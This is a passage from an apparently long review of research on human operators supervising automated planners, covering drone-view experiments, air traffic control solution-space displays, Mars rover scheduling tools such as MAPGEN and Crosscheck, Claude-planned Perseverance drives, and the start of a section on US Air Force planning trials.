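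Operators took over in 31.8% of the trials with conflicting pictures and 7.6% of the others. With four decisions per person in each condition, that is about 42 takeovers compared with 10. The live camera showed that the vehicle could have continued every time, so an out-of-date picture led operators to override the automation when it was correct.

The operators may still have been sensible. Each trial ended as soon as the operator chose, so taking over involved no driving. Fewer people might have done it if it had meant ten minutes of difficult steering. Some participants also found it hard to believe that anyone could have restacked the logs within seconds, which would be a good reason to doubt the live view.

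Decisions took about 3.6 seconds on average, and conflicting pictures did not make them significantly slower. This result is weak because in most trials a still from the drone's video mistakenly appeared several seconds before the request, which gave people a head start. In one type of trial without a conflict, the still did not appear at all.

Participants rated the reliability of the drone's information at 3.2 out of 7 and the ground vehicle's at 5.7. Yet only three said they would rather do without the drone's view, and most wanted it for planning ahead, even after it had misled them. They also rated the system less reliable when it asked for their help than when it made the same journeys alone. Andersson and Othman suggest that a request for help can look like a weakness, which might also explain why people dislike displays that show uncertainty.

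Several participants could not tell when the drone had taken its picture, and two thought it was flying behind the vehicle. The thesis therefore recommends displaying the time difference between the two views, adding a control for moving back and forth through the drone's video, and marking on the map where each image comes from. Andersson and Othman did not test these ideas.

The convoy experiment, in which the age of a report made decisions worse, may not count against them, because operators there could do less with the information. An operator who has a live view of the passage and knows that the other picture is ten seconds old can believe the live one, but an operator who hears of fog reported an hour ago on a road they cannot see has nothing to compare the report with. A display might do better to state how likely the report is to still be true, or offer to send a drone to check.

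The thesis also left out a more dangerous conflict. In its trials, the old picture always showed an obstacle that had since gone, so believing it led to needless caution. But if the drone passes a clear stretch of road and a truck then pulls out beyond the ground vehicle's view, the old picture supports the planned route. Nothing on the screen contradicts the picture, and the operator has no reason to check how old it is.

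### Stated reasons and actual weights

Like the MiDAS boundaries, the chart of rival plans only hints at how the planner weighs one criterion against another. Suppose the planner in the invented case adds one point for each percentage point of fuel, one for each percentage point by which the chance of a clear picture falls short of 100, and *p* for each minute of travel. The lowest total wins:

$$\text{near drone: } 4p + 30 + 30 \qquad \text{robot boat: } 9p + 10 + 10$$

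The planner recommends the drone whenever *p* is more than 8. An operator who sees the recommendation and the chart could work out that *p* is more than 8, but not whether it is 10 or 30. The difference matters if the drone meets a headwind. With *p* at 10, the boat becomes the better choice once the drone is more than a minute late, whereas with *p* at 30, the drone can be more than three and a half minutes late and still be the better choice.

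Stowers's display revealed more because, according to Bhaskara, it showed how the agent weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage by importance. But every group saw those weights, so comparing the displays cannot show whether the weights helped. The agent was also simulated, so the experiment could not test whether a working planner's display would match the planner's calculations.

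The sentences shown with the weights were weaker evidence of the agent's priorities. One stated that a drone called Hawk was the fastest available, but the planner may have chosen Hawk for another reason, perhaps because it was also the cheapest to fly. An operator who mistakes a list of a plan's advantages for an explanation of why the planner chose it over the alternatives may adjust the wrong priority.

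A simple test could show whether operators have learned the agent's weights or only find its reasons plausible. After using the display for a while, they would predict which plan the agent would recommend in new situations. They would predict well only if they had learned the weights. The test would also provide the measurement of operators' understanding that Bhaskara found missing.

The wrong recommendations in Mercado's experiment arose mainly because the agent had not taken into account facts in the messages, so knowing its weights would not have helped much. These were conflicts over data, whereas the Navy's operators had a conflict over goals. Mercado's results are good evidence that showing reasons and uncertainty helps people notice when a planner is missing something, but much weaker evidence that the same display would help an operator who thinks the planner optimizes for the wrong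 goals. That operator may need a way to change the planner's weights, as in OPS-USERS.

When the agent lacks facts, the operator can also supply them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the SAT model to transparency in both directions, so that the agent also receives information about what its human partner knows and intends. Calhoun and colleagues also call for research on two-way communication in IMPACT's interfaces. If an operator tells the agent about fog instead of only rejecting the plan it affects, the agent can account for the fog in every later plan.

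## Air traffic control: testing ecological displays on faulty advice

IMPACT's simulated agent gave accurate reasons even when its recommendation was wrong. Air traffic control researchers have tested a harder case, in which the same bad data distort both the machine's advice and the display people use to check it. Like MiDAS, the display is ecological.

The software proposes a new heading or speed for an aircraft, and controllers review it much as mission operators review plans. Most of this software is still experimental, but a version of the ecological display, called LORD, has been in daily use since March 2024 at Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, where controllers handle up to 5,500 flights a day (TU Delft, 2024). Their earlier software flagged possible problems but left the controllers to work out the solutions. LORD grew out of research by Clark Borst, René van Paassen and Max Mulder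 at Delft University of Technology.

### The solution space display

Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They call a predicted breach of this rule a conflict. This section uses "traffic conflict" instead, to distinguish it from a disagreement between an operator and a planner.

When a controller selects an aircraft, a circular diagram appears around it on the radar screen. Each point stands for a possible velocity, with its direction from the centre showing the heading and its distance showing the speed. Triangles cover the velocities that would bring the aircraft too close to another one.

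Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft B is at the same altitude, 40 miles further north and 40 miles to the east, flying west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in five minutes. B is now 56.6 miles north-east of A.

Subtracting B's velocity from A's gives A's motion relative to B. The two will pass too close if this relative motion points within an angle *θ* of B, where

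$$\sin\theta = \frac{5}{56.6}, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta \approx 5.1^\circ$$

On the diagram, the forbidden velocities form a triangle with its tip at B's velocity, opening in B's direction. Because A and B fly at the same speed, turning A by some angle turns the relative motion by half that angle. At 480 knots, the triangle therefore covers every heading from about 10° left to 10° right of north.

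| Instruction to A | Closest distance to B | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Continue north | 0 miles | Forbidden |
| Turn 8° right | 3.9 miles | Forbidden |
| Turn 12° right | 5.9 miles, passing behind B | Allowed |
| Turn 12° left | 5.9 miles, passing in front of B | Allowed |
| Slow to 440 knots | 2.5 miles | Forbidden |
| Turn 7° right and slow to 440 knots | 5.6 miles, passing behind B | Allowed |

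If the software advises a 12° left turn, the controller can see from the diagram that both this turn and an equal turn to the right are safe. A controller who likes to pass behind other traffic may well turn right. The diagram doesn't show why the software advised turning left, and the MiDAS boundaries had the same gap.

### A gap that isn't there

Radar shows where B is, but the triangles also depend on information that aircraft broadcast about themselves through a system called ADS-B. Some field studies have found broadcast positions up to 7.5 miles from the radar position.

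If B's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its real one, the software puts B 47.5 miles to the east instead of 40. On the display, a 3° left turn appears to leave 6.9 miles between the aircraft, but it would really leave 1.5. Software that calculates its advice from the same broadcast could recommend that turn, and the turn would look safe on the display.

The radar symbol is still in the right place, so a controller could notice that the triangle does not quite point at it, but here the mismatch is only about 5°. Borst's group calculated that people could not spot an error this size by eye beyond about 50 miles.

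In an experiment published in 2017, the group tested whether explicit links between triangles and aircraft would make such errors easier to find. The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft who knew the display well, though none had worked as a controller. All had the full diagram, and half could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The experiment therefore compared two ecological displays, one of which made the connections in the abstraction hierarchy easier to follow, and did not include an ordinary display.

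In each scenario the software gave four pieces of advice and carried out each one after 30 seconds unless the participant vetoed it. Every participant worked with simple and complex traffic, with and without a fault. In every scenario with a fault, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 miles behind its true position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. Participants knew that position errors could occur, but not which aircraft would have them.

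In complex traffic, participants with the links were significantly more likely to find the faulty aircraft and explain what was wrong with its position. The evidence is weak, since each group had eight people and the result only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.046). In simple traffic, the difference was not significant.

Finding the fault did not lead people to reject the wrong advice. Both groups accepted most of the sound advice and much of the wrong advice, and the links made no significant difference to either. One person in each group accepted all of the wrong advice. Both groups reported a higher workload when there was a fault. In simple traffic with a fault, participants with the links also took longer to respond and opened more diagrams, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

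The rules of the simulation explain much of this. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the software had given advice about it, and 10 of the 16 treated the advice mainly as a way to get control. Rejecting the advice would also have unlocked the aircraft, but "accept" was the upper button, and accepting advice about a traffic conflict left less to do by hand. A participant could therefore accept a turn they disagreed with and change it a moment later. Other participants misdiagnosed the fault. They thought the aircraft was to one side of its reported track, which would have made the advice inefficient but not dangerous.

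Many experiments on automated advice, including several with IMPACT, rely mainly on acceptance rates. In this study, acceptance rates alone would not have shown the one benefit the researchers found.

Participants with the links also gave more speed instructions, apparently because they could see more ways to solve each problem. The researchers regard this as a dilemma, because a display that helps people check advice also shows them alternatives, which makes them more likely to disagree with safe advice. In the example, a controller who knew only about the left turn would have to decide only whether it was safe, but one who also sees the right turn may choose it and override the software, even though neither the controller nor the software is wrong.

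### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Software could avoid some of these disagreements by proposing what the controller would have done anyway. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Borst tested this in the MUFASA project. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the project in detail. The term "strategic conformance" means the degree to which a machine's way of solving problems matches its user's.

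No software could reliably imitate an individual controller, so the researchers used recordings:

1. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, a few of them still trainees, resolved a series of traffic conflicts by hand.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned these solutions into "automated" advice.
3. The controllers returned and faced the same situations, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the problem differently, for example by moving the other aircraft.

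All the advice was safe, and controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. They believed it came from a computer, and none reported recognizing their own work.

The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9, and rated them higher. But they rejected 64 of the 256 pieces of advice that repeated their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the number of rejections as 61. Sixteen controllers with eight of their own solutions each would make 128 pieces of advice rather than 256, so they presumably went through the set twice, perhaps once for each of the two levels of automation in the experiment.

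Controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43% of a colleague's. The rejections of their own solutions do not fit well with the idea that operators and planners disagree because they have different goals. Linegang and colleagues' model would predict very few of these rejections, because the same person chose and judged each solution. More than half of the 43% could therefore have arisen without any difference between two people's goals.

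Changing goals may still have played a part. A controller might have wanted to save time in the first week and keep a wide margin in the last. The researchers had also told participants that the advice would always work but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to find their own. These instructions could lead people to reject advice they would otherwise have accepted. Some of the first solutions may also have been poor ones that the controller had learned to improve on.

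Traffic affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 57.0% of the advice in light traffic and 74.6% in heavy traffic, possibly because they had less time to evaluate it. Since none of the advice was dangerous, the experiment can't show whether controllers would also accept dangerous advice more often when busy.

### Looking for the cause

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why people might reject their own solutions. They had 14 Swedish controllers and trainees resolve the same right-angled crossing four times.

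People were more consistent in their general approach than in the exact turns they chose. Seven people always steered the aircraft they moved behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Software that copied one previous solution exactly could therefore match a controller's general approach and still propose a turn the controller would not have made that day. This is probably the best explanation for many of the MUFASA rejections, although the study did not test it on the same people.

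The researchers also tested whether controllers were biased against machines by telling five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a person and some from a computer. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so acceptance rates could not show a difference between the two sources. Two controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In questionnaires, controllers said the "human" solutions were safer and more like their own, though there was no real difference between the sources.

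The third possibility was that the display had not shown enough. MUFASA had used a simplified ring diagram that showed only the headings available at the aircraft's current speed. Controllers had to scroll through other speeds to see the options at each, and remember them. Nine trainees tried both this ring and the full triangles. They accepted 14 of the 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that did not, a difference too small to mean much. The type of display made no difference to acceptance.

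The trainees found that the triangles made the reasoning behind the advice easier to understand. But Westin and colleagues point out that the triangles gave a better overview of the traffic without showing why the software had suggested one solution over another.

The triangles may even have changed which solutions the trainees preferred. Westin found that people used speed changes more often with the full diagram than with the ring, so a solution recorded with one display might no longer be the one they preferred with the other. Whether a planner's advice matches an operator's preference can therefore depend partly on the display.

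A more serious problem with personalized advice is that, as Westin warns, it can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well the software performs. If a controller had a bad habit, the software would recommend it back to them, and they would probably accept it more quickly. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice that matches the controller and gradually introducing better solutions once the controller trusts the system. That could work well if the new solutions are better, but the controller would be relying on trust they developed while receiving a different kind of advice. Personalization could also make handovers harder, because the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing and why.

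### Planners that show what they are reacting to

Recent work has moved from scripted advice to software that generates its own plans. Project Bluebird, a British partnership that includes the air traffic service NATS, has built two such agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules and selects only the next instruction, while Falcon optimizes the plans of several aircraft together. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching the agents direct simulated traffic. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that each agent treated as relevant, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

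The markings showed controllers fairly directly what an agent was taking into account. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. The solution space display would have shown whether the faster aircraft's speed was safe, but not that Hawk was taking it into account.

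Seeing the agents' reasoning did not always make the controllers trust it. They were baffled when Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that they would have let return to its own navigation. An agent could be safe and easy to follow and still fall short of their standards for good controlling. Hawk and the controllers shared the explicit goal of keeping aircraft apart, but the controllers also wanted to avoid unnecessary instructions, and Hawk apparently did not treat such instructions the same way. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but harder to interpret because the plans showed so much more. These findings are preliminary and come from controllers who were watching traffic rather than directing it, and Procter and colleagues do not report how often the controllers' objections were right.

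*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes keeping the most detailed explanations for training and validation. Its display lets controllers replay how the software classified each traffic conflict, which strategy it chose from a ranked list, and how the plan changed. The paper argues that this much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine work.

Another approach is to base the planner on the display. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, describe an algorithm that starts at an aircraft's position, finds the points it could fly to without a traffic conflict, and repeats this from those points until it finds a route to the exit. Its routes can include several turns, whereas existing displays generally handle problems with a single turning point. In tests with 20 simulated aircraft, the version they favour found a safe route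 for about 99% of flights. In a simulated Dutch sector, it took about three milliseconds per route, so a controller could try alternatives with almost no delay.

Such a planner and its display would at least be based on the same set of possible routes. The controller still might not know why the planner chose one of them, because the basic version minimizes flight time, a pre-programmed goal that the forbidden zones don't show. Zou and colleagues also tested a version that trades delay against distance from other aircraft, so somebody has to choose how to weight the two. They distinguish between an algorithm whose steps people can inspect and one that people understand, but they have not yet tested whether controllers understand theirs.

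### Objections from practice

The display can become cluttered because every nearby aircraft adds a triangle, and in busy airspace the triangles overlap. The Swedish trainees preferred the full diagram but rated it much more cluttered. Professional controllers made the same complaint about a Delft prototype for merging arrivals at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The designers usually respond by showing less at a time. For MUFASA, after feedback from controllers, they reduced the triangles to a ring, left out anything more than eight minutes away and coloured the zones by urgency. This makes the screen easier to read but removes options the controller might have used. Even with the simpler version, several Shannon controllers felt "driven" by the display and assessed traffic less thoroughly when they were busy.

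TU Delft describes LORD as intuitive, but Borst's group writes in its account of the faulty-advice experiment that ecological displays are not intuitive by default and always need some training. The experiment's results support this. Only three of the eight participants with the links discovered the most efficient way to use them, which was to click on the triangles closest to the proposed course. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong advice. The researchers had deliberately not taught the technique, so a short lesson might have improved the results considerably.

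An ecological display can also be used to train people and then removed. In another Delft experiment, students who had learned with one performed about as well after its removal as students who had learned from instructions, though they reasoned more about their goals. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) conclude that new displays must at first supplement the existing ones, because aviation has strict standards for instruments and for certifying training. This is sensible, but it gives people more to look at.

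Critics have long worried that operators will trust a well-drawn picture even when the data behind it are wrong. Designers of ecological displays reply that people have often diagnosed faults better with these displays than with conventional ones, mostly in simulated process plants. They attribute this to showing related data together, so that a faulty value looks out of place. A faulty value stands out only if the display also includes something the fault has not affected, which in the Delft experiment was the radar symbol. If the radar symbol and the triangles had both used the false position, the links between them would have looked normal and would not have revealed the fault.

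A display that draws the exact limit of what is allowed may tempt people to go up to it. In the crossing example, an 11° right turn puts A just outside the triangle and leaves 5.4 miles between the aircraft. If B then flies only 10 knots slower than expected, the distance falls to 4.9 miles, which breaks the rule. A 20° turn would have left plenty of room, but the display shows both turns as equally allowed.

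Delft researchers accept that ecological displays can have this effect but deny that the method makes it inevitable. They propose drawing rules and procedures as well as physical limits. The triangle already does this to some extent, because it shows the 5-mile rule, and aircraft that break that rule are still a long way from colliding. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, which controllers could be allowed to adjust. Drawing the triangle for 7 miles instead of 5 would raise the smallest permitted turn from about 10° to 14°. But a controller who knows that the last two miles are a buffer may start to use them, particularly on a busy day when the wider triangles leave few gaps.

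## Mars rovers: operators and planners in daily use

Most of the experiments described so far took a few hours, but NASA's Mars teams have worked with automated planners for years, first on Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, and since 2021 on Perseverance. Their experience shows what happens to disagreements when operators have time to learn how a planner behaves and developers have time to change it.

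A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so a rover operator can't step in at the last moment as an air traffic controller can. Operators approve a plan in advance and find out later how it went.

### From request to command

Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues developed MAPGEN, the planning tool for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, and describe the rovers' daily cycle in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*.

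1. The team studies the latest data to find out what condition the rover is in and what surrounds it.
2. Scientists request observations for the next sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. They have only a rough idea of the available resources, so the mission encourages them to ask for too much. That way, no capacity goes to waste.
3. An operator uses MAPGEN to combine the requests with engineering tasks in a plan that obeys the safety rules and fits the rover's limits on power, time and data.
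4. Scientists and engineers criticize the plan at a meeting and approve it, sometimes with small changes.
5. Engineers turn the plan into commands, check them and send them to Mars.

The team had 19.5 hours for all of this. Because the scientists asked for more than the rover could do, the operator always had to leave something out and then defend that choice at the meeting.

### Why operators rarely used "plan all"

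MAPGEN offered three levels of automation. "Plan all" built the whole plan. "Plan selected goals" fitted a few chosen requests into the existing plan, and "place selected goals" put one activity as close as possible to a time the operator picked.

"Plan all" produced plans with nearly as many observations as possible, which was its own measure of success. Operators rarely used it because the plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting, and were often poor in ways the software did not measure. Most operators instead added a few requests at a time. The result was similar, but they understood each step and had a complete plan ready at almost any moment.

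The software accepted firm limits but had almost no way to record preferences. Scientists could require three pictures of the atmosphere to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but they could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Pictures at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00 would satisfy the rule just as well as pictures at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00, so the software would not detect the serious error that scientists would see in the first plan.

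The model also left out which observations the scientists would least mind losing, the preferred battery charge at the end of the plan, and how hard the plan would be to turn into commands. Bresina and colleagues thought it infeasible to formalise everything that makes a plan good. They knew the planner lacked some of the operators' goals and relied on the operators to supply them.

When an operator moved one activity, MAPGEN changed the rest of the plan as little as possible, moving other activities only as far as the rules required. Suppose an operator has arranged 14 observations, and a complete reshuffle would make room for a fifteenth. The new plan would score better, but it could undo choices the operator made for reasons not encoded in the software, and the operator would have to check the whole plan again. Making only small changes has a drawback too, because they may never lead to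 a much better plan that requires starting over.

Operators wanted more control of this kind, such as a way to freeze part of a plan. But the developers' clearest lesson was that MAPGEN needed better explanations. When an activity would not fit, the software could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints. During planning, such a list could contain hundreds of constraints, many from the software's own decisions about the order of activities. Only the developers used these lists to work on plans, and only to find bugs. They later found ways to make the lists about ten times shorter, but an operator in a hurry could still have dozens of items to read.

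Bresina and colleagues do not report how often operators used each function or compare MAPGEN with planning by hand. Some of their lessons influenced the planning system for the next rover, Curiosity, as Bresina and Morris (2007) describe in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*.

### Perseverance's scheduler and Crosscheck

Perseverance's team has used a scheduler called Copilot since the rover landed. Its first job was to decide when the rover should sleep, wake and warm up its parts (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). The rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. Motors and instruments may also need heating before use, which takes longer in colder air.

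Copilot takes activities in order of priority and gives each one a time that fits its constraints and everything already in the schedule. It never moves an activity once it has been scheduled. JPL chose this simple method because the same core algorithm would later have to run on the rover's computer. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, estimate that a modern phone has fifty times as much computing power as the rover. A computer on Earth could search for better schedules, but operators would then learn less about how the rover would behave.

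Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe Crosscheck, the tool that explains the scheduler's results. Crosscheck shows the schedule after each step. An operator can click on an activity to see which times each of its constraints allowed, and so why the scheduler placed it where it did. If an activity is missing from the schedule, a note lists the constraints that clashed.

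To produce the note, Crosscheck first finds where in the order the activity stopped fitting. For the fortieth activity, it might run the scheduler with only the first twenty. If the activity fits, the obstacle comes later in the order; otherwise, it comes earlier. Halving the range each time takes about six runs instead of forty. Crosscheck then looks for the smallest group of constraints that have no time in common, trying single constraints, then pairs, then groups of three.

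In realistic plans, it has never needed a group larger than three. MAPGEN produced lists of hundreds, and much of the difference is probably due to Copilot's simpler scheduler. MAPGEN kept activity times flexible, so an explanation had to follow chains of constraints through the plan, whereas in Copilot every earlier activity already has a fixed time.

### A "why not" explanation

Suppose an operator wants a 30-minute panorama after a drive, and it is missing from the schedule. In this invented case, three constraints apply.

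| Constraint | Times it allows |
|---|---|
| The light is right only from 13:00 to 15:00 | 13:00–15:00 |
| The panorama must follow the drive, which ends at 14:10 | From 14:10 |
| The camera can't run during a radio pass from 14:30 to 14:45 | Until 14:30, and from 14:45 |

Any two of these leave enough time. The first two, for example, leave 50 minutes from 14:10. But all three leave only 20 minutes before the radio pass and 15 minutes after it, so Crosscheck would list all three. The operator could accept the light until 15:15 or have the drive finish by 14:00. The radio pass probably can't be moved, because it depends on a spacecraft overhead.

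If the operator extends the time limit to 15:15, the scheduler may still leave the panorama out because of the battery. Suppose the charge would be 43% before the panorama, the minimum is 40%, and the panorama uses 5 percentage points, including heating and time awake. The charge would fall to 38%, so the scheduler leaves the panorama out and Crosscheck shows the reason.

The operator can then open a list of earlier activities, with the largest energy users at the top. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, heating for the drive used about 232 watt-hours and heating for the robotic arm about 162. Together they made up more than 90% of the energy on the list. An operator might move the arm work to a warmer part of the day, when the arm needs less heating. The list can be misleading because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, which have no effect on the shortage.

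When Crosscheck shows that no time was available, it means that none was left after the scheduler had placed the more important activities. In the first part of the example, starting the drive ten minutes earlier might have made room for the panorama too, but the scheduler would not try this once it had placed the drive, so the operator has to think of it. In model reconciliation, the explanation would be complete once the operator understood why the panorama was missing, whereas Crosscheck is meant to help the operator get the panorama back into the plan.

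The evidence for this comes from weekly test sessions during Crosscheck's development. Agrawal and colleagues report that feedback was positive and that users could usually tell from the notes alone what to change. Some users did not know terms such as "valid intervals", and they needed to understand the priority order to follow everything on the screen. The paper gives no numbers and does not compare people working with and without Crosscheck.

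### Handing the schedule to the rover

On 5 October 2023, Perseverance began to schedule its own activities. Until then, operators had given each activity a fixed time, with a margin in case it ran long. On Curiosity, activities had taken an average of 28% less time than predicted, according to Agrawal and colleagues. A rover with a fixed schedule could therefore spend a lot of time awake but idle.

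The onboard planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity ends early or late, and at regular intervals. Reich and Chien counted about 16 rounds of scheduling per sol on average and as many as 55.

Operators now approve limits, such as the earliest and latest start of each activity, and the rover chooses the exact times. This makes unstated preferences riskier, because nobody on Earth sees the final schedule until the rover has carried it out. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that users already know what they want and "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it".

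JPL introduced the change gradually. Waldram (2025) explains in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that in the first phase, activities could start earlier or later than expected but had to stay in order. The planner could reorder them only later. More than 150 people took part in the training, and an expert on the new system joined the daily planning for about six months. Even so, Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust were often harder than building the software.

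The planner still surprised experienced operators, who expected it to schedule activities at times that saved energy. About nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as the limits allow, even if waiting for warmer air would reduce the heating needed. The team taught operators to expect this. Hazelrig and colleagues also favoured a tool on Earth that would adjust the limits to save energy before the plan went to Mars.

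The onboard software has a setting for preferred start times, but Waldram lists it among the features the mission decided not to switch on because they were not useful enough to justify enabling them. So about twenty years after MAPGEN, a scientist who wants a reading as close to noon as possible still has no direct way to specify that preference. Narrowing the time limits would help, but would also make the activity more likely to drop out of the schedule.

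Other surprises came from the way the software modelled the rover. Workarounds for heating reduced the planner's margins, but operators were not shown the reduction. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the rover sometimes seemed to disobey the laws of physics. In March 2025 the mission was still using three power models that did not agree.

The model on Earth tended to produce pessimistic energy estimates, so it rejected some activities that the rover would have had enough energy to run. The team got around this by marking some activities as optional. The model on Earth ignores the energy these activities need, and the rover runs them if it can. Hazelrig and colleagues describe this workaround under the heading "Lie, Cheat, and Steal". In one case, it let the rover film dust devils two hours earlier than planned, when they were easier to see.

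Operators can check a plan in a simulator built from the rover's real software. JPL first considered simulating every way a sol might unfold, but settled for the most likely one because the rover's routine rules out many of the others. After each sol, a program redraws the plan with the times the rover actually used. Operators can learn from these records how the planner tends to behave, much as they can learn from the Caspian replays how the rover chose its path.

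### What the onboard planner gained

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the onboard planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025. Over more than 300 of those sols, 96% of the optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the number of activities the team had scheduled directly.

Chien calls this analysis informal, and the 7.7% is hard to interpret. Operators might have included some of the same activities as ordinary requests under the old system, so the real gain from them could be smaller. But the figure also leaves out a benefit Chien considers more valuable. The rover saves energy and needs fewer sols just to recharge, so long projects finish sooner.

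Two newer accounts support a substantial gain. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) cites a paper that reports an increase in science productivity of more than 10%.

The planner also caused problems, but none serious enough for the team to abandon it. Waldram attributes 25 of the mission's 159 incident reports since October 2023 to the new system, a count that includes anything new in operations. Six involved failed activities. By March 2025, planning one sol took less than six hours on average, an hour less than at the rollout, though the mission had aimed for five.

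These figures are better evidence than the feedback on Crosscheck because they are based largely on what the rover did. But people who built or ran the system reported most of them, and comparing the years before and after 2023 also captures changes in terrain, scientific targets and the team's experience. JPL could remove much of this uncertainty with a simulation. Reich and Chien say testers converted real plans from about 500 earlier sols into the new format. Simulating the old and new versions with the same temperatures and activity lengths would show how much time and energy the planner itself saves.

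### The drives planned with Claude

In December 2025, JPL had Anthropic's Claude plan the routes for two Perseverance drives. Rover drivers normally mark waypoints up to 100 metres apart, and the rover navigates between them on its own.

Before drawing the path, Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples from the orbital images and slope data, according to JPL. Anthropic notes that Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL created for its rovers. The engineers ran their simulation on a virtual copy of Perseverance, so they could also check that the commands worked with the rover's software.

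According to JPL's announcement, the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but this can only be true of the first version, because the drivers changed the path at the sand ripples when they reviewed it. The obvious fix would be to give Claude the ground-level pictures the drivers relied on, though neither account reports that JPL has done so.

The simulation could not replace that review. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team sent Perseverance up a slope in autumn 2024 that seemed simple because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives stopped early. The drivers eventually got the rover up by steering towards an area where rocks showed through the soil. People had planned the route, but a simulation that assumed normal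 grip would have approved it whether it came from a person or an automated planner.

Perseverance completed both of Claude's drives, but this is weak evidence that the waypoints were good, because the rover can steer around obstacles that a route planner has missed. Maimone and colleagues report that over 90% of all its driving was autonomous, although in their own breakdown only about 75% was in the mode where the rover avoids hazards by itself. The second drive covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 98 metres an hour. The rover averages 93 metres an hour in its hazard-avoidance mode, so the route was at least not unusually slow.

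The engineers' estimate that Claude would halve route-planning time is a forecast, and neither account gives measured times for the two drives. A fair test would have drivers review routes without knowing whether Claude or a colleague had drawn them, and would count the corrections and the hours, including checking time. Some routes should contain deliberate faults, because drivers who have seen many good drafts may begin to check them less carefully.

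In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing a new AI tool to prepare the rover's routes. Neither NASA nor Anthropic appears to have published results from further drives planned with Claude.

### Visible reasons and measured benefits

| Tool | What operators can see before approving | What they can't easily see | Evidence of benefit |
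|---|---|---|---|
| MAPGEN | How moving one activity affects the others | Why an activity won't fit | Years of daily use, but no comparison |
| Crosscheck | Which constraints clash and what uses the most power | Whether rearranging the plan would fit everything in | Users' comments in test sessions |
| Onboard planner | The limits on each activity and one likely schedule | The exact schedule and some of the margins | Flight records and a reported gain of more than 10% |
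| Claude's routes | The path, the commands and the simulated drive | What made Claude choose that path | Two completed drives and an estimate of time saved |

The evidence of benefit is strongest for the onboard planner, but operators can't see its final schedule until the rover has carried it out. Its gains come mainly from using time and energy that fixed schedules wasted, so they don't show that explanations improve plans. Crosscheck may have helped operators accept the planner and state their limits correctly, but nobody seems to have measured this. JPL could test this by giving operators the same faulty plans with and without Crosscheck's notes, then comparing how long the repairs took and how many of the scientists' requests remained in the repaired plans.

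## US Air Force trials: judging AI-generated courses of action

An air battle manager, who directs aircraft and supporting forces from a control station, may have only minutes to check a plan, while Perseverance's operators have hours. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see how far software could speed up this work. The software proposed courses of action, the military term for the alternative plans a commander chooses between.

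In the third experiment, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. During that experiment, a general on the programme told reporters that some of the mach^ines' plans in the second experiment would not have worked.

### Three experiments and two successors

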